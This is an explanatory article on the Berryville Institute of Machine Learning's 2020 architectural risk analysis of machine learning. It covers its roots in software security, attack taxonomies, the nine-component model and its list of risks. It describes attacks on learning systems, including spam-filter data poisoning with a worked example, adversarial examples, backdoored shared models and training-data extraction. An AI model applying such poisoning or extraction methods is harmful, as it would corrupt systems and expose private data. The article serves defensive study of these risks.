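# Architectural risk analysis of machine learning systems around 2020

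## How software security moved from single bugs to the design of systems

An architectural risk analysis (ARA) reviews a system's design, part by part and as a whole, to find weaknesses before or while engineers build it. In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a group of four people in Berryville, Virginia, published an ARA of machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer (the document is dated 13 January, but BIML gives the publication date as 20 January). *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes a generic system of nine components and lists 78 risks in it. The group wanted engineers to secure such systems while designing them, whereas most earlier work had dealt with attacks on finished systems. They also said they had done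 the work mostly to organise their own thinking.

The method was much older than the institute, and it came from ordinary software.

### Penetrate and patch

In the 1990s companies moved everyday programs onto the internet, and outsiders looked for mistakes in them. When someone found a hole, the press reported it, the vendor patched it, and the search began again. Security engineers came to call this cycle "penetrate and patch". Commercial security testing usually followed a similar pattern, according to *Testing for security during development* (McGraw, 1997). A hired "tiger team" attacked a network after the product's release, and if the team got in, the vendor patched the specific hole it had used. McGraw argued that developers should instead analyze security-critical code with techniques that had worked in software safety.

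A tiger-team test tends to find one or two holes. Fixing them leaves the rest of the program unchanged, and nobody learns why the holes were there. By about 2000, a few engineers had concluded that the underlying problem was badly built software, and in 2001 John Viega and Gary McGraw published *Building Secure Software*, a book on how to build it better. The idea was slow to catch on. In a 2019 interview with The Parallax, *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, McGraw recalled that in 2000 he could not convince anyone it was a good one.

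Building security into software requires distinguishing bugs, which are mistakes in the code, from flaws, which are mistakes in the design and remain even if the code implements that design correctly.

The buffer overflow is a textbook example of a bug. A program sets aside room for, say, 64 characters of a user's name, then copies in the input without checking its length. A longer input spills into neighbouring memory, and a careful attacker can choose what is written there. Adding a length check fixes the bug without changing the program's design.

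*Architectural Risk Analysis*, the fifth chapter of McGraw's *Software Security* (2006), takes an example of a design flaw from a study of Diebold voting machines by Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and his students. A voter put a smart card into the terminal and voted, and the terminal then cancelled the card by rewriting a value stored on it. Anyone able to make a card could program it to ignore that command and vote again. The terminal also recorded a card's serial number only when its holder decided not to vote, so the counting system could not separate the real votes from the extra ones. A programmer could have written every line of the code exactly to specification, because the mistake was in the design, which relied on a card that the voter carries into the booth. Design reviewers call this ignoring a trust boundary, which is a line in a design where one side has to check whatever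 the other side sends.

McGraw wrote, without citing a source, that flaws make up about half of all security problems. He also wrote that nobody finds design defects by staring at code, and that automated tools mostly catch bugs while finding flaws takes human expertise. The Diebold case is slight evidence against his claim about staring at code, since Rubin's team worked from the source code. However, the team added that outsiders could have discovered even its most serious outsider attacks without that code.

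### How an architectural risk analysis proceeds

McGraw wrote the 2006 chapter while he was chief technology officer of Cigital, a company that carried out such reviews for clients, and most of the chapter's evidence comes from his own cases. He complained that each team of experts at the time improvised its own method, so nobody could compare the results. He proposed a process with a preparatory step and three kinds of analysis.

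To prepare, analysts draw a one-page overview of the system. They read the documents, interview the developers, and show the main components as boxes and the connections between them as arrows. McGraw called this the "forest-level" view and reported that more often than not no such picture exists. At one company of about a hundred people that ran an online day-trading system, only one person knew how all the parts worked, and McGraw's team spent most of its first week interviewing that person.

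Even a crude diagram of a system can expose a security problem without anyone reading the code. A web application might have four tiers: the customer's computer, a web server, an application server and a database. An encrypted tunnel protects the customer's password on its way to the web server. The diagram shows that the tunnel ends there but the password travels on to the application server, so an eavesdropper could read it. The designers can add a second tunnel or encrypt the message itself.

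After the overview, the analysts do *attack resistance analysis*, in which they check the design against known attacks. They go through checklists and the literature on secure design, match known attack patterns to the components, note the resulting risks, and then show that the attacks would work. To show this, they may draw an exploit graph, a flowchart of the access and steps an attacker needs. This analysis finds known problems well but is poor at finding new ones. McGraw's best example of a flaw it can find is WEP, the early encryption scheme for wireless networks, which misused cryptography so badly that its security collapsed.

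*Ambiguity analysis* is the step meant to find new problems. At least two analysts study the system separately, explain to each other how it works, and investigate the points on which they disagree. McGraw traced the technique to his team's 1998 review, for Visa, of Java Card, a version of the Java language for smart cards. None of the standard attacks applied in any obvious way. But when the team members began to describe how the system worked, as opposed to how it might fail, they found that they understood it differently, and the misunderstandings pointed to security risks. One of the flaws he credited to this kind of analysis was an object-sharing mechanism in which one piece of code could lend a function to a second, which could then pass it on to any other. He conceded that ambiguity analysis works best with very experienced people and that newcomers learn it best by apprenticeship.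 The process therefore only partly cures the ad hoc practice he complained of, because finding new problems still depends on who does the analysis.

In *weakness analysis*, the team examines everything external that the system depends on, including libraries, frameworks, the network, the platform, and even the compiler that builds the program. They write down what the designers assumed about each of these and ask what happens if the assumption fails. For example, researchers found that Java's mechanism for calling code on another machine "failed open", letting requests through when it should have blocked them, so every system that relied on it was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

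The findings then need ranking. In the 2006 chapter risk is a quantity:

Risk = probability × impact

One traditional version puts it in money. The annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is the loss from a single event (SLE) multiplied by the expected number of events a year (ARO):

ALE = SLE × ARO

If an unauthorised stock trade costs $150 to reverse and happens 100 times a year, the annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is $15,000, which a trading firm might decide to accept. McGraw thought ALE was a useful but rough measure, far from a design instruction, and he preferred to rate probabilities as high, medium or low. The calculation is of little use for a generic machine learning system, which has no owner or business that could lose money. In the 2020 report, "risk" more loosely means anything about a component or the system that could lead to a security or reliability failure, with or without an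 attacker.

McGraw also said that analyzing a system part by part has a limit, because engineers can assemble secure components into an insecure whole. He called the problem of putting the parts back together unsolved.

### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Microsoft had a closely related method, which it called threat modelling. A development team breaks an application into functional components, examines every point of entry and traces the data through. The checklist that goes with it is STRIDE, named after six categories of attack:

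- spoofing: pretending to be someone else
- tampering: altering data or code
- repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove
- information disclosure: exposing data to people who should not have it
- denial of service: making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege: gaining rights the attacker should not have

McGraw thought Microsoft's process was sound but should have been called risk analysis. In the older usage, a threat is an actor, such as a fraudster or a malicious insider, and threat modeling means describing who might attack. He included STRIDE in his own procedure as one of the checklists for attack resistance analysis, but warned that such lists miss new attacks, just as a virus checker misses viruses that aren't in its definitions. The dispute over terms faded, and by 2019 he and his co-authors at BIML were writing that people sometimes call an ARA a threat model.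 The full procedure still differs from a STRIDE checklist because ambiguity analysis can begin without any list of attacks.

### The vocabulary of machine learning

A junk mail filter illustrates the basic terms of machine learning. Its developers collect messages and label each one as junk or genuine, which gives them a dataset. In training, a learning algorithm uses the dataset to adjust a set of numbers, called parameters, until the filter's classifications match the labels as closely as they can. A very simple filter might have one parameter for each word and add up the values of the words in a message. Larger systems have millions of parameters or more. Training produces a model, which consists of the structure and its learned parameters. Using the model on a new message is called inference.

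Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers usually choose hyperparameters by trial and error.

Developers divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, which they use to tune hyperparameters and watch for overfitting, and a test set, which they use to measure performance after training. Overfitting happens when a model memorises its training data; McGraw and colleagues compared the result to a lookup table. A spam filter that has memorised a thousand junk messages word for word catches all of them but may let through a new one in which the sender has changed a phrase.

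In fine-tuning, developers take a trained base model, often somebody else's, and train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This saves labour but also carries over the base model's flaws. Analysts look for this sort of dependence in borrowed software when they do weakness analysis.

Developers train an offline system once and freeze it before deployment, while an online system keeps learning in use. If a junk-mail filter learns from users who click "not junk", a spammer with enough accounts can slowly train it to accept his messages by clicking too. McGraw and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most common systems ran offline, which they thought had some security advantage because an online system is exposed to bad data for longer.

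### BIML and its programme

McGraw left Synopsys, the company that had bought Cigital, in January 2019 and founded BIML the same month with three associates. Harold Figueroa directed a machine intelligence laboratory at Ntrepid, a company whose board McGraw chaired. Victor Shepardson was an artist and a research engineer there. Richie Bonett was at the College of William & Mary in 2019, and *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) Gets $150,000 Open Philanthropy Grant* (2021), a press release carried in Dark Reading, describes him as a systems engineer at Verisign. McGraw had published on machine learning some 25 years earlier, as a student of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The four met weekly around McGraw's kitchen table, according to an announcement of a talk by McGraw from Laurel Ridge (2020), a community college.

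McGraw told Laurel Ridge that around the time Cigital was sold, he noticed the hype about machine learning and wondered whether the field had made any real progress. He found little apart from faster computers and much larger datasets. He told The Parallax that engineers were building machine learning systems without thinking about security, which reminded him of software in the early 1990s. In the 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues wrote that journalists covered researchers' spectacular attacks on machine learning as breathlessly as they had once covered each new software exploit, while the underlying engineering got little attention.

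The comparison with the 1990s is closer for the reaction than for the harm. Hackers in the 1990s were breaking into systems that people used every day. When McGraw was asked in 2019 whether anyone had hacked machine learning algorithms, he pointed to academic papers, and the 2020 report calls the attacks "theoretical". There was at least one public case, in which internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce bigoted remarks. A vendor can patch a software bug, but it is unclear whether machine learning has an equivalent, and McGraw left open whether these systems can be fixed at all.

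McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) set out the group's plans in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, published in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in August 2019. The three threads of research were a taxonomy of known attacks, a hypothesis about representation, and an ARA of machine learning systems in general. The taxonomy, which BIML had first published that May, sorts attacks into six categories.

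Representation here means the form in which a system holds information, from the encoding of its input to the internal patterns it learns. The hypothesis is that control over representation is essential to understanding the attacks, and that better representations would make systems safer. Developers usually test a model on data drawn from the same source as the training data. A good score therefore does not guarantee good performance on other inputs, which an attacker is free to choose. Models also absorb variation that is irrelevant to the task. For example, adding a little of the right noise to an image of a turtle has caused some classifiers to label it a rifle.

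McGraw and colleagues suggested two defences that follow from this. Developers could score how typical each input is of the training data. They could use the scores during training to exclude unusual examples that would skew the model, and during use to detect when the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. They could also remove irrelevant variation from inputs before the model processes them, much as human hearing covers only a limited range of frequencies. The article reports no experiments on either idea, and the four presented their whole argument as a working hypothesis.

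McGraw and colleagues argued for an architectural risk analysis (ARA) because of what earlier security work had left out. Nicolas Papernot, for instance, had applied Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic security principles to machine learning, but they read his work as advice for protecting an existing system and wanted to go further into its design. They planned to draw on published lists of common design flaws and to consider what happens when a machine learning system becomes one component of a larger product. The report that followed five months later covers the security of machine learning, not its use as a security tool. They offered the report as a baseline, and engineers still have to analyse the design of their own systems.

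## Attacks and risks: two ways to describe what can go wrong

Before 2020, most researchers who catalogued machine learning security problems listed attacks. An attack taxonomy sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the part of the system targeted. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual reason for starting with attacks, which is that security engineers evaluate a system by identifying the classes of attack on it, checking how well it withstands each class, and then strengthening it. An architectural risk analysis instead starts from the parts of the system, and many entries in BIML's list involve no attacker.

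### Three axes for attacks on a spam filter

Barreno and his co-authors published a preliminary taxonomy in 2006 and extended it in 2010. They had in mind classifiers that separate harmful items from harmless ones, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch a network for break-ins. They sorted attacks along three axes:

- influence: a *causative* attack changes what the system learns, through control over some of its training data, while an *exploratory* attack exploits mistakes the trained system already makes
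- security violation: an *integrity* attack gets harmful items past the system (false negatives), while an *availability* attack makes it block harmless ones (false positives)
- specificity: a *targeted* attack concerns one particular item, while an *indiscriminate* attack covers a broad class of them

Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack, which Barreno and colleagues illustrated with stories about spam. In one causative integrity attack, a spammer wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends a harmless message with the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only which words occur treats the two messages as identical, so after retraining on the harmless one it may let the pitch through. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts. It is also harder with a word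 like "Viagra", which already marks a message as spam.

In the availability version, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam until the filter associates those words with spam and begins to block real mail. Exploratory integrity attacks are simpler because the spammer only disguises the message until the existing filter misses it.

The axes also define a game between attacker and defender in which every classification carries a penalty. In a causative attack, the attacker moves before the filter has learned. The defender's high penalties are for missed spam in an integrity attack and for blocked legitimate mail in an availability attack. Specificity determines whether those penalties apply to a few messages or many.

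All eight classes are about making a classifier err, so none covers an attacker who wants to learn about the private data behind it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, largely the same group, added privacy as a third kind of security violation.

### Attacks along the data path

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) examined the whole path that data takes, not only the learning algorithm. In a running system, sensors or databases supply the input, software processes it, the model produces an output, and another system or a person acts on that output. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera captures a road sign, software extracts the pixels, the model classifies the sign as a stop sign, and the car brakes.

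A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can feed data in, affect processing or take data out. Papernot and colleagues defined it by following the path of data through the system. An attacker might interfere with the collection or processing of data, corrupt the model or tamper with its output. Attackers can also interfere while training data is being gathered, before anyone uses the system.

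The attacker's position on the path also determines how hard the attack is. If he cannot reach the model's input directly, his changes must survive the earlier steps. Papernot and colleagues described an experiment in which Kurakin and others printed images they had altered to mislead an object-recognition model, photographed the printouts and gave the model the photographs. The model still misclassified them.

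The survey also grades attackers by what they know and can do. A *white-box* attacker has some inside information, such as the model's parameters or its training data, while a *black-box* attacker can learn about the model only by sending inputs and watching the outputs. During training, the weakest attacker can only read the data, a stronger one can add to it or change it, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm.

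BIML was therefore not the first group to follow the data from collection to output. McGraw and colleagues complained that earlier work had only begun to scratch the surface of secure design, but they were referring to Papernot's *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), not the 2016 survey, which they did not cite. At each point along the data's path, Papernot and colleagues recorded what an attacker could do, while BIML recorded what could be wrong with the design, whether or not anyone exploited it.

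By 2019 there were enough surveys for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to attempt a common vocabulary. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft numbered IR 8269, drew on more than a dozen earlier papers. Their taxonomy has three main branches: attacks, defences and consequences. Within the attacks branch, they sorted by target, technique and knowledge:

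- target: the physical world of sensors and actions, the digital representation of the data, or the model
- technique: what the attacker does during training, such as altering data, or to the trained system, such as evading it or querying it for information
- knowledge: black box, white box, or a "gray box" in between

Earlier surveys treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues gave consequences a separate branch because the outcome also depends on the defences and is not always what the attacker intended.

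NIST took public comments on its draft (NIST 2019) until 30 January 2020, the month BIML published its report. The draft's successor, finalised in January 2024, still focuses on the attacker. It classifies attacks by type of learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST released a newer edition on 24 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*.

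### BIML's six categories

McGraw and colleagues also made an attack taxonomy, and theirs is much smaller. It classifies attacks by how they compromise a system (by manipulating its behaviour or extracting information from it) and by which part they target (the training data, the input or the model). This gives a grid of six cells, shown here with an example in each.

| | Manipulation | Extraction |
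|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Publishing false figures to sway a financial forecasting model that learns from them | Querying a model to find out whether a certain person's records were in its training data |
| **Input** | Altering a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a speed limit sign | Inferring facts in a patient's medical record from the drug dose a model recommends |
| **Model** | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour and waiting for others to adopt it | Querying a company's private model in order to build a copy |

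The grid has separate cells for two attacks that researchers had both been calling "model inversion", recovering training data and recovering the input behind a particular output. Manipulation is harder to classify in online systems, where today's input becomes tomorrow's training data. McGraw and colleagues call an attack input manipulation if it changes how the system handles that input, and data manipulation if it changes how the system handles later inputs. By this test the watch spammer manipulates data, even though he only sends email.

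McGraw and colleagues called the NIST draft a helpful guide to the literature and their own scheme a better fit for people trying to secure a system. Their simpler grid, however, leaves out what the attacker knows, which largely determines what the attacker can do. It also has no cell for attacks on output, although someone who gets between a model and its users could change the answers, a risk BIML ranked tenth in its top ten. Flooding a service until it stops working has no obvious cell either, because the grid uses manipulation to mean attacks on integrity and extraction to mean attacks on confidentiality. Some of these omissions were deliberate, as the group had decided to ignore most attacks on the surrounding infrastructure. Both attacks do appear in its list of risks.

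### From one attack back to its risks

McGraw and colleagues described an attack as a "coordinated exploit of a set of risks" that compromises a system. One attack can therefore exploit several risks, and different attacks can exploit the same risk. They used "risk" loosely, to cover reliability as well as security.

The watch spammer is a good case to trace. In the Berkeley taxonomy his attack belongs to a single class (causative, integrity, targeted), and in the BIML grid it occupies a single cell. The list of risks gives more detail. Each risk has a label made up of its component, a number and a short name, and McGraw and colleagues gave three labels for this sort of slow manipulation:

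- [data:7:online]: an attacker can gradually shift the dataset of a system that is still learning
- [alg:1:online]: an algorithm that keeps adjusting itself in use can drift away from its intended purpose
- [inference:1:online]: an attacker can push a running model past its boundaries

The trick also fits at least two other entries, though the report does not make the connection. [raw:2:trustworthiness] applies because the filter learns from messages that anyone can send. [raw:6:representation] covers the way a system encodes its input, and a harmless message can stand in for the pitch only because this filter discards word order.

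The possible repairs depend on the risk. The operator could periodically reset the filter to a known state, which would give the spammer less time to work. McGraw and colleagues recommended this control for [inference:1:online]. Or the designers could encode word order so that the two messages no longer look the same. Screening new messages for anomalies, another of BIML's controls, would probably help less, because the spammer wrote his message to look normal. A designer who knows only the class of attack knows that the trouble comes in through the training data, but would still have to work out which design decisions let it in.

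### What a list of attacks leaves out

Suppose an intrusion detector raises so many false alarms that the staff stop reading them. If an attacker caused the alarms by poisoning the training data, Barreno and colleagues would call it a causative availability attack. If the designers just built a poor detector, the problem fits none of the eight classes, even though a real intruder gets in just as easily. BIML lists the problem as [system:6:cry wolf], regardless of who caused it.

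Tabassi and colleagues acknowledged that design flaws and biased data can also harm a machine learning system, but the literature they were surveying excluded these from security because nobody intends them as attacks. Microsoft's November 2019 list of failure modes, however, covered unintended failures as well as attacks.

BIML's top ten includes both kinds. McGraw and colleagues wrote that some of the ten come from deliberate attackers and others from mistakes by well-meaning engineers, which attackers can also exploit. They did not say which was which, but at least three of the ten need no attacker: results that nobody can reproduce, overfitting, and errors in how engineers encode the data. In slides for a July 2022 talk, McGraw gave this as his reason for preferring the name "machine learning security" to "adversarial machine learning", which implies that an attacker does the hard work.

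Attack taxonomies also omit weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, though this omission is less clear-cut. A taxonomy compiled from published attacks reflects the interests of the people who published them. Papernot and colleagues found that work on poisoning dealt almost exclusively with classifiers, and three years later Tabassi and colleagues reported that most research still concerned supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), typically for classifying images. An analyst who examines a design part by part can identify a weakness before anyone publishes an attack on it. For instance, [inference:3:hyperparameters] describes an attacker who changes a model's settings after its evaluation, so that the system in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. McGraw and colleagues cited no case of anyone doing this.

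Taxonomies built from axes can also point to attacks that hardly anyone has tried, because combining the axes produces classes even when no examples exist. In August 2019, McGraw and colleagues had found few examples of model manipulation in the literature, but the category followed from the same axes as the other five, and they argued that it deserved attention because developers share models so freely. The survey by Papernot and colleagues includes a table of known attacks on trained models, and some of its cells are empty. For example, it lists no study of an attacker with full access to a model who tries to find out whether a certain person was in the training data. An empty cell like this can prompt research, much as an unexploited risk can. However, the axes cannot generate problems that have no attacker.

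### Overfitting and adversarial examples

McGraw and colleagues ranked overfitting eighth in their top ten security risks, though most engineers would treat such memorising of the training data as a quality problem. They argued that an attacker needs to move only a short distance from a training example to fool an overfit model, but they cited no experiment for this.

The evidence in Papernot and colleagues' survey does not support a close link between overfitting and being easy to fool. In one experiment, a model with near state-of-the-art accuracy on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of deliberately altered digits. A model that does so well on unseen digits is not overfit in the ordinary sense. Papernot and colleagues attributed such errors to models extrapolating too linearly to inputs unlike their training data. Overfitting may make the problem worse, but avoiding it would not have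 prevented this model's errors.

Overfitting has a firmer connection with privacy. In a membership inference attack, as Tabassi and colleagues described it, the attacker exploits the difference between a model's confidence on its training examples and on other examples. This difference tends to be large when the model has memorised its training data. Overfitting is therefore a security risk for a hospital that lets outsiders query a model trained on patients' records, but mostly an accuracy problem for a model trained on public weather data. BIML's definition covers both cases because it includes reliability, so an engineer can't tell from the label alone which one he has.

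BIML lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, both as an attack, under input manipulation, and as the risk [input:1:adversarial examples], first in the top ten. If an attack exploits a set of risks, it should not also be one of them. In the NIST draft's glossary, Tabassi and colleagues separated the terms more carefully, defining an adversarial example as an input and an attack as an action against a learning system. The risk would then be a third thing, the model's tendency to misclassify such inputs.

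BIML's list has separate entries for an attack, the weakness behind it and the result. The attack is [input:1:adversarial examples]. The entry [alg:5:blind spots] covers gaps in what an algorithm has learned, which can make a system easier to attack with such examples, and [output:3:miscategorization] covers the resulting wrong answer. McGraw and colleagues offered no specific control for the attack, but for the weakness they suggested a more robust representation of the data, which engineers could act on. The list also includes data poisoning and model theft, which are attacks, so some of its 78 entries are not risks by the report's own definition.

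### The case for starting from the attacker

On the attack-centred side, however, Papernot and colleagues held that security can only be measured against the goals and capabilities of the adversaries a system is meant to withstand. Barreno and colleagues likewise required a statement of what the system must protect and a profile of the attacker's motives and abilities. On this view, an entry such as "data sources are not trustworthy" may be true, but nobody can test it until someone specifies who would tamper with the data, how much of it they control and what they want.

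Specifying the attacker does make precise results possible. Papernot and colleagues cited a theorem by Kearns and others about an attacker who can alter a share β of the training examples. If the defender wants an error rate no higher than ε, then for any learning algorithm

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For a defender to get 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1), the attacker must control no more than 0.1/1.1 of the examples, or about 9%. Experiments can also be compared by the share of examples the attacker has to alter. The survey reports that an attacker who could only flip labels, and chose them at random, had to flip about 40% of them to degrade one common type of two-class classifier. Flipping 30% did similar damage when the attacker started with the examples the model was most confident about.

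BIML's entry on poisoning has no such numbers. McGraw and colleagues advised engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and to what extent. Barreno and colleagues had raised this question in almost the same words ten years earlier. For this risk at least, BIML relied on describing the attacker's capabilities.

The reply goes too far if it covers every entry on the list. An engineer can count an intrusion detector's false alarms per day without imagining an intruder, and can check whether a result is reproducible by training the model again. Only the security risks in the narrower sense can't be measured without assuming an attacker. Tests based on a threat model can also be only as complete as its list of attacker goals. In 2010, an engineer could have tested a spam filter against all eight Berkeley classes and passed it, even though anyone who queried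 it in the right way could extract private mail from its training data.

Neither group measured risk in the older sense of probability times impact. Tabassi and colleagues used terms from risk assessment for their three branches but did not estimate likelihoods, which they expected to depend heavily on the application. McGraw and colleagues ranked their top ten risks without numbers.

An engineer analysing a real system can take a risk from the list and specify the missing attacker. For [data:7:online], the attacker might be a spammer who sends 1% of the messages the spam filter retrains on and wants one particular advertisement delivered. The engineer can then simulate the attack, raising the spammer's share of the messages until the advertisement gets through.

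## The nine-component model and the list of 78 risks

To test for a risk on BIML's list, an engineer has to know where in a system it arises. McGraw and colleagues wrote that every machine learning design deserves its own analysis. Because they weren't analyzing a particular system, they described a generic one, divided it into nine components and looked for risks in each. They expected that a risk in the generic system would almost certainly turn up in any specific one, giving engineers a head start on their own analysis.

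### The nine components

Four of the components are processes, and five are things or collections of things. In BIML's diagram, ovals stand for the processes, rectangles for the collections and arrows for the flow of information.

The flow begins with *raw data in the world*, such as the messages that the developers of a junk mail filter collect. McGraw and colleagues use the term broadly, to cover future training data, model parameters, test inputs and whatever the system handles in operation. In *dataset assembly*, the first process, engineers clean, label and filter this material and put it into a consistent format so that a learning algorithm can use it. This preparation takes up much of the human work in machine learning. The results are the *datasets* used for training, validation and testing.

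The *learning algorithm* learns from the training set, and *evaluation* tests whether the trained system does what its designers want. Once in use, the system receives *inputs*, which need the same careful preparation as the training data. An *inference algorithm* applies the trained *model* to these inputs and produces *outputs* that a person or another system acts on.

The inference algorithm therefore combines the model, which comes from the developers, with inputs that come from outside. If the outputs get out into the world, developers may later collect them as raw data and so feed them back into the start of the process. In an online system the inputs also serve as training data, so the components overlap.

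Dividing a system into components on paper does not protect it. McGraw and colleagues call components natural trust boundaries, where engineers can install controls, but elsewhere they warn that the logical boundaries of a data pipeline often make poor trust boundaries. The two statements are compatible if the first is about where a boundary could go, since engineers still have to build it. They also note that, in practice, many machine learning systems end up inside one large software container with no internal boundaries.

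### Google's translation system as an example

To show how the generic components fit a real system, McGraw and colleagues mapped them onto Google's Neural Machine Translation system, which Wu and others at Google had described in 2016. The raw data came from Google's internal datasets. Google was not entirely clear about the sources but mentioned Wikipedia and news sites. In dataset assembly, the engineers arranged the text into pairs of sentences, one in each language. A separate model split the words into "wordpieces" and marked where each word began. The engineers also tried whole words, single characters and a mixture, but wordpieces worked best. The pairs then went into a training set and a test set.

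In the mapping, the learning algorithm is a neural network with three parts: an encoder that processes the source sentence, a decoder that generates the translation, and an attention module that lets the decoder focus on the relevant source words. For the evaluation component, the mapping describes how the engineers first trained the network to assign high probability to known translations, until a measure of its prediction error stopped improving. They then refined it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, until it produced consistent test-set scores on BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality.

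The last four components are simpler. The inputs are sentences in one language, and the outputs are sentences in another. The model consists of the hyperparameters and millions of learned parameters. The inference algorithm is mapped to the public interface, Google Translate.

McGraw and colleagues called the mapping straightforward, but parts of it don't fit their own definitions. The encoder and decoder are the structure of the model, while most of what the mapping lists under evaluation is training. An engineer who followed it could look for training problems, such as a failure to converge, in the wrong part of the risk list. The mapping also has no validation set. In the group's description, results on the test set determined when training stopped, although they wrote elsewhere that developers should use the test set only after learning is complete. A score on data that influenced training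 tends to overstate how well the model performs.

The next step would be to go through each component's risks with the translation system in mind, which McGraw and colleagues expected to be easy and fruitful but did not do. A few risks follow quickly from the mapping. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so [raw:2:trustworthiness] applies. The reliance on BLEU raises [eval:4:science], an entry on weak evaluation methods that cites a review of BLEU's validity. People who paste a confidential letter into Google Translate show it to Google, which is [inference:5:user risk]. The mapping needs only nine short entries, and even a rough one is enough to start this kind of discussion.

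### Three attack surfaces

McGraw and colleagues also divided the diagram, roughly, into three attack surfaces:

- deployment: the model and the inference software, along with the web servers and hardware that support them
- engineering: the process of building the system, from the datasets to the trained model
- data sources: the places from which the raw data come

Deployment is the easiest to attack because an attacker can study a public interface or a device indefinitely. Ordinary computer security matters most here, along with understanding what the outputs reveal. The engineering process is further from the running system but completely determines its behaviour, and sensitive data may be most exposed there. The group recommended operational security for this process, which largely means controlling who inside the organisation can access what. Data sources are further away still, but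 an attacker may be able to alter them easily without anyone noticing.

For a translation service, the three surfaces would be the public website, the company's own training machines, and the sites from which it gathers text. An attacker who plants false translations on those sites has succeeded before training starts and doesn't need to attack the website. McGraw and colleagues compared this to robbing a convenience store instead of a bank, because the store has less money but much less protection. They advised engineers to find the similarly weakly protected targets in their own systems. The division into three surfaces works less well for online systems, where deployment and data sources overlap.

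### Counting the risks

McGraw and colleagues used the risk labels, such as [raw:8:looping], for cross-references. After each component's risks, they listed controls, some for a particular risk and some generic. They gave no totals for each component, so the figures in this table come from counting the printed entries by name.

| Component | Label | Kind | Risks | Risks with a control of their own |
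|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | raw | collection | 13 | 4 |
| Dataset assembly | assembly | process | 8 | 1 |
| Datasets | data | collection | 7 | 1 |
| Learning algorithm | alg | process | 11 | 5 |
| Evaluation | eval | process | 7 | 2 |
| Inputs | input | collection | 5 | 2 |
| Model | model | collection | 5 | 1 |
| Inference algorithm | inference | process | 6 | 2 |
| Outputs | output | collection | 7 | 0 |
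| System-wide | system | – | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 79 | 18 |

The list contains 79 risks instead of 78 because two inference risks, hyperparameters and confidence scores, are both numbered 3. The published figure probably came from adding up the highest number in each component's list, which gives 78. At least four cross-references also have the wrong number. For example, the control for dissimilar datasets is numbered 4, but the risk is numbered 3. Readers can usually identify the risk by its name, but software that used only component and number would lose one of the two inference risks numbered 3.

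The ten system-wide risks arise between components or only when the components work together. Dark Reading's article on the release, *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, attributed all 78 to the individual components. The mistake was easy to make because McGraw and colleagues stated only near the end that the figure includes the system-wide risks. They listed 69 named risks under the nine components.

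The first three components all concern data and account for 28 of the 79 risks, which fits the group's belief that data matter most to the security of a machine learning system. But the number of risks listed for a component is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The learning algorithm has the second-longest list, yet the group considered it a far smaller security risk than the data.

Fewer than a quarter of the risks have a control of their own. The list also includes seven generic controls, all for the first three components, but nothing for outputs or for the system as a whole. McGraw told Dark Reading that the work was more about identifying risks than about what to do with them, and that identifying them was "more than half the battle". This is plausible for feedback loops, which engineers can often break once they have noticed them, but less plausible for adversarial examples, which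 researchers had identified years earlier without finding a reliable defence.

### The top ten

McGraw and colleagues opened the list with the ten risks they considered most important. Some combine several entries from the longer list.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial examples | Slightly altered inputs cause wrong answers | input:1 |
| 2 | Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data from which the system learns | data:1 |
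| 3 | Online system manipulation | An attacker slowly retrains a system that learns in use | alg:1, inference:1, data:7 |
| 4 | Transfer learning attack | A compromised or unsuitable base model causes unexpected behaviour in the fine-tuned system | data:2, model:1, model:2 |
| 5 | Data confidentiality | An attacker extracts sensitive training data from the model | raw:1 |
| 6 | Data trustworthiness | Data sources or sensors are unreliable, or somebody tampers with them | raw:2 |
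| 7 | Reproducibility | Nobody can repeat the reported results | alg:2 |
| 8 | Overfitting | The model memorises its training data | eval:1 |
| 9 | Encoding integrity | The way engineers encode or filter the data biases the model | assembly:1, raw:5, raw:10 |
| 10 | Output integrity | An attacker changes the answers on their way to the user | output:1 |

Problems with reproducibility, overfitting and encoding integrity can arise without an attacker, whereas the group's descriptions of the first five risks and the last all involve one. The data trustworthiness risk may or may not involve an attacker, because a sensor can break down by itself or someone can blind it.

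McGraw and colleagues gave no likelihood or impact for any of their top ten risks and no method for ranking them. They wrote only that they had considered the system as a whole and picked what they believed were the top risks, yet the top ten includes none of the ten system-wide risks. They ranked adversarial examples first, although they also said that these were getting so much attention that they crowded out other important risks. Six of the top ten include at least one entry from the three data components, which is consistent with the group's emphasis on data.

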